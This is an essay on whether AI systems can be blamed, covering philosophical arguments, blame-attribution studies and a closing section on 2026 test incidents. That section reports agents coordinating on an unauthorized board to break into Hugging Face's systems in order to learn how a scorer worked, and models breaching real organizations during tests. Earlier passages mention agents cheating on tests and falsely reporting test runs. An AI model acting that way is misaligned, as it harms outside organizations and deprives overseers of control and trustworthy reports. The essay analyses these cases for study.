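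He then imagines a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, and so are the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed. In practice nobody can question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

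Kiener's dilemma is less severe if the company is a group agent, because it can then answer for its engineers collectively, though not for Dan or the regulator. A more serious objection is that answering for something is not the same as being to blame for it, so a gap in blame could remain however much people explain. Kiener replies that blame may still be right when the answers reveal a fault, and that it is unclear why anyone would need blame otherwise. This reply seems fair for Carol and Dan, whose conduct he describes as blameless.

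Gogoshin accepts that gaps arise but doubts they matter much. On this view, our blaming practices were already badly flawed, and their real benefits, such as encouraging people to behave responsibly, do not require finding a culprit for every harm. John Danaher worries more that the public, which expects the law to punish somebody, may lose trust in it if nobody is punishable. Both could be right, since people can lose trust over something that should not matter to them.

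### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that a machine can be responsible. They imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time, his passengers aren't looking and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over. They also imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. It detects a man in the same lane, registers that nobody is watching, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, it is hard to see why Tesber isn't blameworthy too.

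They mean blameworthy in Watson's attributability sense, in which conduct reveals something bad about the agent. The argument relies on an account of blame by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder:

1. An agent is blameworthy for harmful conduct if the conduct is explained by its lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. (An intrinsic desire does not derive from another desire.)
2. AI systems such as Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
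3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. That lack explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Several theories of desire support the second premise, although it sounds the strangest. On one, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one represents as likely to bring it about, and Tesber has this disposition towards profit. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and a designer can give a machine a state with that function. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an agent desires something if representing it makes a learning signal more likely, such as the signal that makes a dancer more likely to repeat a step after a partner smiles. Reinforcement learning works much like this. Only the theory that ties desire to feelings of pleasure leaves the premise in doubt, because nobody knows what physical or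 functional properties feelings require.

The learning theory may not cover all current systems. If a chatbot's training has ended and its reward signal is off, it is unclear whether it still has desires under that theory when people use it. It might still have them under the theory about dispositions.

The fourth premise needs care, because not every absence explains what follows. Crops may fail because the rains did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth. Altehenger and colleagues say the missing thing must be a realistic possibility that would have made a difference. They do not blame toddlers for lacking a developed desire to avoid killing people, because a toddler could not easily have had one. Tesber could quite easily have had this desire, because its programmers could have put it there.

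But if that is why Tesber is blameworthy, it is also an excellent reason to blame the programmers, who could have given the taxi a goal of not killing people but did not. Altehenger and colleagues say their view is compatible with blaming designers too. However, a stronger case against Tesber makes it less likely that there was a responsibility gap for Tesber to fill.

### Understanding and answering

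Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their goals, so a robot is like a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that this may make punishment unfair but does not change what the agent is like. If Travis became ruthless because evil neuroscientists altered his brain, he is still ruthless. Attributionists would give the same reply about Robert Harris's childhood, but it will not persuade volitionists in either case.

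Another objection is that Tesber does not understand what it is doing. Travis knows what a man is and disregards him, whereas Tesber might contain only a label for an object of a certain size that has stopped moving. Someone who has never heard of a thing isn't indifferent to it, so a taxi with only this label would be more like a driver who honestly mistook the man for a sack. The story avoids this problem by giving Tesber a good deal of knowledge, including that nobody will learn of the killing. Engineers would have to find out whether a real system had such knowledge before calling it ruthless. Keshet would say that even a rich representation means nothing to the machine itself. Altehenger and colleagues consider general arguments of that kind, such as John Searle's, highly controversial and unconvincing, but do not try to refute them.

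There is a stronger case that present machines cannot answer for what they do. Altehenger and Menges concede in *The point of blaming AI systems* that current systems cannot explain or justify how they reached a decision, and that it is unclear whether a chatbot can ask for forgiveness. Engineers are working on systems whose decisions people can trace, including some with a recorder like an aircraft's. People may learn from a recording why the taxi did not stop, but making a recording is not acknowledging that the man was owed anything. Christian List discusses systems that someone might build, and sees no obstacle in principle to one that could be a moral agent and have the information and control that responsibility also requires.

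The wrong-subject argument, that moral words apply only to agents and machines are not agents, depends on what "agent" means. If it means something that acts on beliefs and goals, in List's minimal sense, many AI systems are plausibly agents. If it means someone who can answer to others, machines are not agents for now, but then moral words also apply to non-agents, since we can call a small child's act cruel although the child cannot answer for it. The argument works only for words that require someone who can answer for the act, such as "guilty" and "owes an apology".

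The kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend is a bad opinion of the system together with disapproval of what it did, without resentment, punishment or any demand. This is close to what Smart called dispraise. They would say that it differs from grading apples because calling an agent "ruthless" is a judgment about what it cares about. But the dead man's family would probably not feel that anyone had been held to account.

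### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges also argue that blame serves several valuable purposes, and that if blaming AI systems would still serve enough of them, we have some reason to do so, whether or not the systems are blameworthy. Other considerations may outweigh that reason.

Altehenger and Menges agree that blame can't make a wrongdoer suffer if the wrongdoer has no feelings, but they don't think this purpose is valuable anyway. Blame might change a system's behaviour if the system could recognize blame and learn from it, and a machine would at least not respond by blaming somebody else. Blame can also register protest, show commitment to a norm and start a moral conversation even if its target never hears it, since people usefully condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Finally, people can adjust their relationship with a system. Altehenger and Menges imagine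 an AI butler that neglects the staff rota to search the internet for bargains, so the household stops relying on it.

But blame is not the only reaction that serves these purposes. A household also stops relying on a dishwasher that floods the kitchen. The slaveholders, unlike the butler, were fit to blame while they lived, and we condemn them for what they did then. Protest against a self-driving car that endangers pedestrians makes sense, but perhaps because everyone understands it as a protest against the firm that set the car's priorities. A reaction can be useful even if its target does not deserve it, as in Collins's defence of anger at structures.

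Altehenger and Menges reply that whether a target deserves blame usually matters because blame hurts, and blame does not hurt a machine. This removes the objection that blaming a machine is unfair to the machine, but the blame may still be unfair to a person if it draws attention away from whoever is at fault or falls on someone who isn't.

They take that worry seriously but reply that sometimes no person is at fault, and sometimes a bystander must respond on the spot. Suppose a robot waiter serves white customers first. A bystander who condemns the robot aloud shows the other customers that she is on their side, but she could do that equally well by saying that the restaurant should not use the robot.

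In 2023, families of Medicare patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. They allege that it denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The company denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. On either account, people are answerable for the denials, rather than the algorithm. They are the reviewers and their employer if the company is right, and those who kept using the tool if the families are right.

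*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses the case and argues that institutions should study the blame people direct at AI systems, even though those systems cannot be responsible. The complaint "I don't know how it works" suggests that the designers explained too little. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the system took over a decision that staff should have kept. "The AI is unethical" suggests that an outcome breached a shared norm. This is sensible advice if investigators treat the complaints as leads to check, since a patient may blame an algorithm for a refusal that a person made.

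### "Unethical", "dishonest" and "bullshit"

Complaints such as "the AI is unethical" or "the chatbot is dishonest" can either describe a pattern in what the system does or attribute a motive to it.

| Complaint | As a description | As imputing a motive |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot is dishonest" | It produces statements at odds with the information it has | It aims to make people believe falsehoods |
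| "The agent cheated on the test" | It got its score by a route the rules exclude | It represented the rule and broke it to get the score |
| "The hiring program is prejudiced" | It rejects equally good applicants from one group more often | It holds that group in contempt |

Anyone with the records can check the descriptive claims, which may be serious enough to justify withdrawing a product. The claims about motive need further evidence. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has run a test when its log shows no test. The report is false whatever its cause. If the false reports stop once they no longer raise the agent's score, the score probably contributed to them. That supports imputing a goal to the agent in List's minimal sense, but it does not show malice.

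In the 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and has misperceived it. On their account, the program aims to produce text that looks like human writing, and it produces true and false statements in the same way.

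"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes *soft* bullshit, speech produced without concern for the truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also involves trying to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper firmly concludes that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Whether ChatGPT also produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions, and the paper's position on that is more tentative.

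Calling a chatbot's output "soft bullshit" may imply blame, though the term seems only descriptive. Arpaly and Schroeder give the desire to tell the truth as a likely example of a desire for something right. If Tesber is blameworthy for lacking a desire not to kill, then by the same reasoning a chatbot with goals but no concern for truth would be blameworthy for its false statements. People who accept the word "bullshit" but reject the argument about Tesber therefore need to explain how the two cases differ. They could say that ChatGPT has no goals of its own, so its lack of concern for truth is like a printing press's.

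The charge that a model is indifferent to truth is also partly empirical. Developers can reward a model for correct answers or for admitting ignorance, and that training process is not wholly indifferent to truth. The model's statements then track the truth to some degree, which tests can measure. But a company that rewards confident guesses fits Frankfurt's description of indifference to truth fairly well.

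### How people assign blame

Ordinary people blame machines, at least in experiments. In "Guilty Artificial Minds" (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which an agent knowingly runs a risk of serious harm. The agent was a person, an organization or a robot controlled by AI, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants judged the three about equally blameworthy and attributed similar mental states to them. They were unwilling to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a metaphorical sense, even when offered that option. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest this may be because people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame.

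"Blaming Humans and Machines" (2023), by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, reports three studies with a total of 1,153 participants. Participants blamed the designers and users of an AI system more when the system was unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed the designers, the users or the system. Their blame for the system depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was appropriate. Many participants thus seem to have already had a view about the wrong-subject argument, so we cannot use their answers to judge whether the argument is sound.

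Nguyen and colleagues tested whether blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on people. Each of 199 American participants judged two of four cases, one of which was the deleted data. Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI system, its user and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

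Of the 190 participants whose answers passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. They did so more often where the company had contributed to the harm, as with the deleted data (37% of answers), than in a case about a weight-loss plan where the company had not (10%). Assigning fault to the AI system correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with how far participants credited everyday AI systems with planning or feelings. Two-thirds of participants rated those systems at zero for both pain and pleasure.

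Three participants who began with identical answers about a leaked manuscript show what could happen next.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One of the three gave the AI system's whole share of the blame to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to the shares they already had. The third moved it to the victim and the user, and also lowered the company's share. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". If we count only shifts larger than a proportional division would produce, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

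The lower figure seems the better measure of a mistake, because it is reasonable to share out the remaining blame proportionally. The higher figure depends on the assumption that a company should bear all the fault of its product, as an employer does for an employee in American law. One participant held that view, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Whichever figure is used, the worry about misdirected blame should extend to the person harmed. When people can no longer blame the machine, some blame that person, who may lose compensation as a result.

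The study measured legal fault, which is narrower than moral blame. Because the same people answered twice, it also cannot show how they would have judged the company if nobody had mentioned blaming the AI system.

### Test incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned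 actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

By the institute's figures, 112 runs included no such action. If all the runs used the same set-up, the set-up did not force the actions, and "the test made it happen" is false if it means that the test made them unavoidable. The system had other options and usually took one of them.

But this variation does not show that the system chose. A worn brake may fail on one stop in twelve under identical conditions. Language models generate words partly at random, so two runs can diverge after a single different word. The 19 actions also occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, when we would expect about 18 runs to be affected if the actions were independent. Perhaps one unsanctioned action made the next more likely, or perhaps the institute counted a single course of conduct as several actions.

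Whether or not the runs were bunched, the figures are a problem for blaming the system in the way Altehenger and colleagues propose. If the same model ran every time, it had the same goals in all 122 runs. Those goals may help explain why the rate was 8% rather than zero, but they cannot explain why it was these ten runs rather than others. So any blame would fit the model's general tendency better than its conduct in a particular run, whereas we usually judge people by starting from what they did on a particular occasion.

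More informative tests would change one thing at a time. Researchers could tell the system plainly that an action is forbidden or, without forbidding it, mention that it would harm strangers, and see whether the rate falls. Neither statement would affect a brake. If the rate fell only when the system had signs that someone was watching, its behavior would resemble Tesber's conduct in the dark lane. These comparisons need many runs, because a result of 10 in 122 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 14%.

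METR's finding that most of OpenAI's agents joined the attack is harder to interpret, because the agents were in contact and did not act independently. METR also judged that the attack seemed primarily motivated by learning how the test's scorer worked, more than by stealing the answers. Here "motivated" can describe what the agents' messages and actions were aimed at, without implying that the agents bore Hugging Face ill will.

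A developer's statement that a test was misconfigured explains how a model could reach a real organization, but not why the model used the access when it could have stopped. The misconfiguration might explain more if the model was told in its instructions that everything within reach was part of the exercise. Its conduct would then resemble that of the nurse misled by the mixed-up charts. The logs should show whether the model had signs that the organization was real, and what it did after they appeared.

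"Misconfigured" also describes something that people did. Whoever set up the test contributed to the breach and was obliged to guard against it, so on Kiener's account they owe the three organizations an answer even if they were careful. The people who trained the model may owe one too, since a mistake in the test's settings does not explain why the model attacked what it could reach.
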